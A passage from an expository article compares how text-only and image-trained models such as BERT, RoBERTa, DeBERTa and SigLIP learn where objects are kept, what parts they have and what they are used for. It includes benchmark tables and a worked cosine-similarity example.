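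All the models then answered text-only questions by choosing one of three endings. For "You are likely to find a document folder in", the options were a file drawer, a Madagascar jungle and minerals. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Relation | BERT | BERT with captions | UNITER | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 52.4% | 63.7% | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| Part and whole | 62.8% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 68.5% |
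| Use | 72.4% | 65.4% | 71.5% | 74.2% |

For places, the whole improvement came from the captions, and adding the images didn't help. RoBERTa was trained on far more ordinary text than BERT but did only slightly better, so for this relation the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. People apparently mention where things are when they describe a picture. For parts, RoBERTa did about as well as BERT with captions, and images added another 2.5 points. For uses, neither captions nor images improved on the original BERT, perhaps because captions tend to describe the objects in a picture but seldom their uses.

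Image captions also tend to leave out where objects are in relation to each other. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of web images, express a spatial relation visible in the image. People write "a cat and a dog" even when the cat is to the left of the dog. The researchers found that larger models and more data of the same kind were not enough for models to learn such relations. When they specifically instructed caption writers to include this information, the captions contained more of it, and training on them helped.

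#### Text and images in newer models

Oneata and colleagues compared newer models on a wider range of object knowledge. They trained a linear classifier for each of 278 properties, such as being green, being eaten and growing on trees, and tested it on new objects. For text models, the input was the vector of the object's name. For image models, it was the average vector of several pictures of the object. The scores are F1 in percentage points above what guessing would give:

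| Model | Learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | text | 39.1 |
| DeBERTa v3, a relative of BERT | text | 45.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | text | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 |
| SigLIP's image encoder | images with text | 50.1 |
| The same encoder, untrained | nothing | 15.4 |

The best text-only model scored almost as high as the best model trained on both images and text. DeBERTa led GloVe by only 6.4 points, far less than BERT's lead in Da and Kasai's study. A smaller lead would be expected if much of BERT's came from naming the property in the sentence. DeBERTa's true lead may be slightly smaller still, because its vectors came from ten sentences per object written by GPT-4o, and those sentences may have revealed some of the properties.

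Most surprisingly, Swin-V2 beat GloVe despite learning without any words, and image models did well even on functions. Oneata and colleagues warn that a classifier may not have learned the property itself. For example, everything that tastes good is food, so a classifier could predict "tastes good" by recognising food, which is easy to do in a picture. Text has similar shortcuts, so the nearly equal scores don't prove that image models and text models know the same things.

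A more controlled comparison also found little benefit from images. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,400 questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. They compared four pairs of models, each a text model and a version of it with added image training, and found that image training raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The best of all the models got 69% right, and people got 86%. Most of the difficulty was with questions about shapes, directions and the positions of body parts, and it remained after image training.

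Images helped older models a lot with sizes and positions, but helped newer models much less with object properties in general. The two results are compatible, since people rarely write how large a sofa is compared with a mountain but often mention that a lemon is sour.

### Is indirect evidence enough?

A text need not say that fridges are in kitchens if both words keep the same company. Suppose we count how often three words appear near "fridge", "kitchen" and "bathroom" in a small invented collection of texts, in which no sentence mentions a fridge and a kitchen together:

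| | milk | dinner | shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| kitchen | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| bathroom | 0 | 1 | 8 |

If we treat the rows as vectors, the cosine between "fridge" and "kitchen" is

$$\frac{8 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 8 + 0 \cdot 0}{\sqrt{80}\,\sqrt{80}} = 0.8$$

and the cosine between "fridge" and "bathroom" is only 0.06. In the same way, static vectors can link a fridge to a kitchen without a single sentence that states the connection.

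Gordon and Van Durme describe further clues. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees normally have them. Static vectors lose most of this information because it depends on words such as "but" and "no". BERT can in principle use this information, but it handles negation poorly, so it probably doesn't use all of it.

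For rooms, the reply holds fairly well. Jebbara and colleagues picked people's first choice of room far more often than chance by comparing static vectors alone. This method should work best for things that people use where they keep them, such as a stove or a toilet. A vacuum cleaner is harder, because people write about it together with carpets and living rooms but may keep it in a cupboard under the stairs. People mention chairs and lamps with too many rooms for the method to single one out. The improvement from captions also suggests that BERT's original training text left out some of the information it needed.

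"Wheel" and "driver" both often appear near "car", but that doesn't show which one is part of the car. To learn this, a model needs phrases that mention the part in passing, such as "the car's front wheel" or "a table with a broken leg". Such phrases are common for wheels and legs but probably rare for the pump inside a dishwasher, which few people write about unless it breaks. Knowing which words appear together also doesn't show how many parts an object has or how they fit together, and models have had difficulty with these questions too.

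People often mention the usual uses of objects in writing, because the action is the point of a sentence about somebody cutting bread or reading a book. In Yang and Silberer's test, BERT did better on uses than on places or parts, even without captions. But a model has to infer unusual uses, such as turning a screw with a knife, from properties like rigidity. BERT captured rigidity imperfectly in Da and Kasai's study, and much larger models still have trouble with such inferences.
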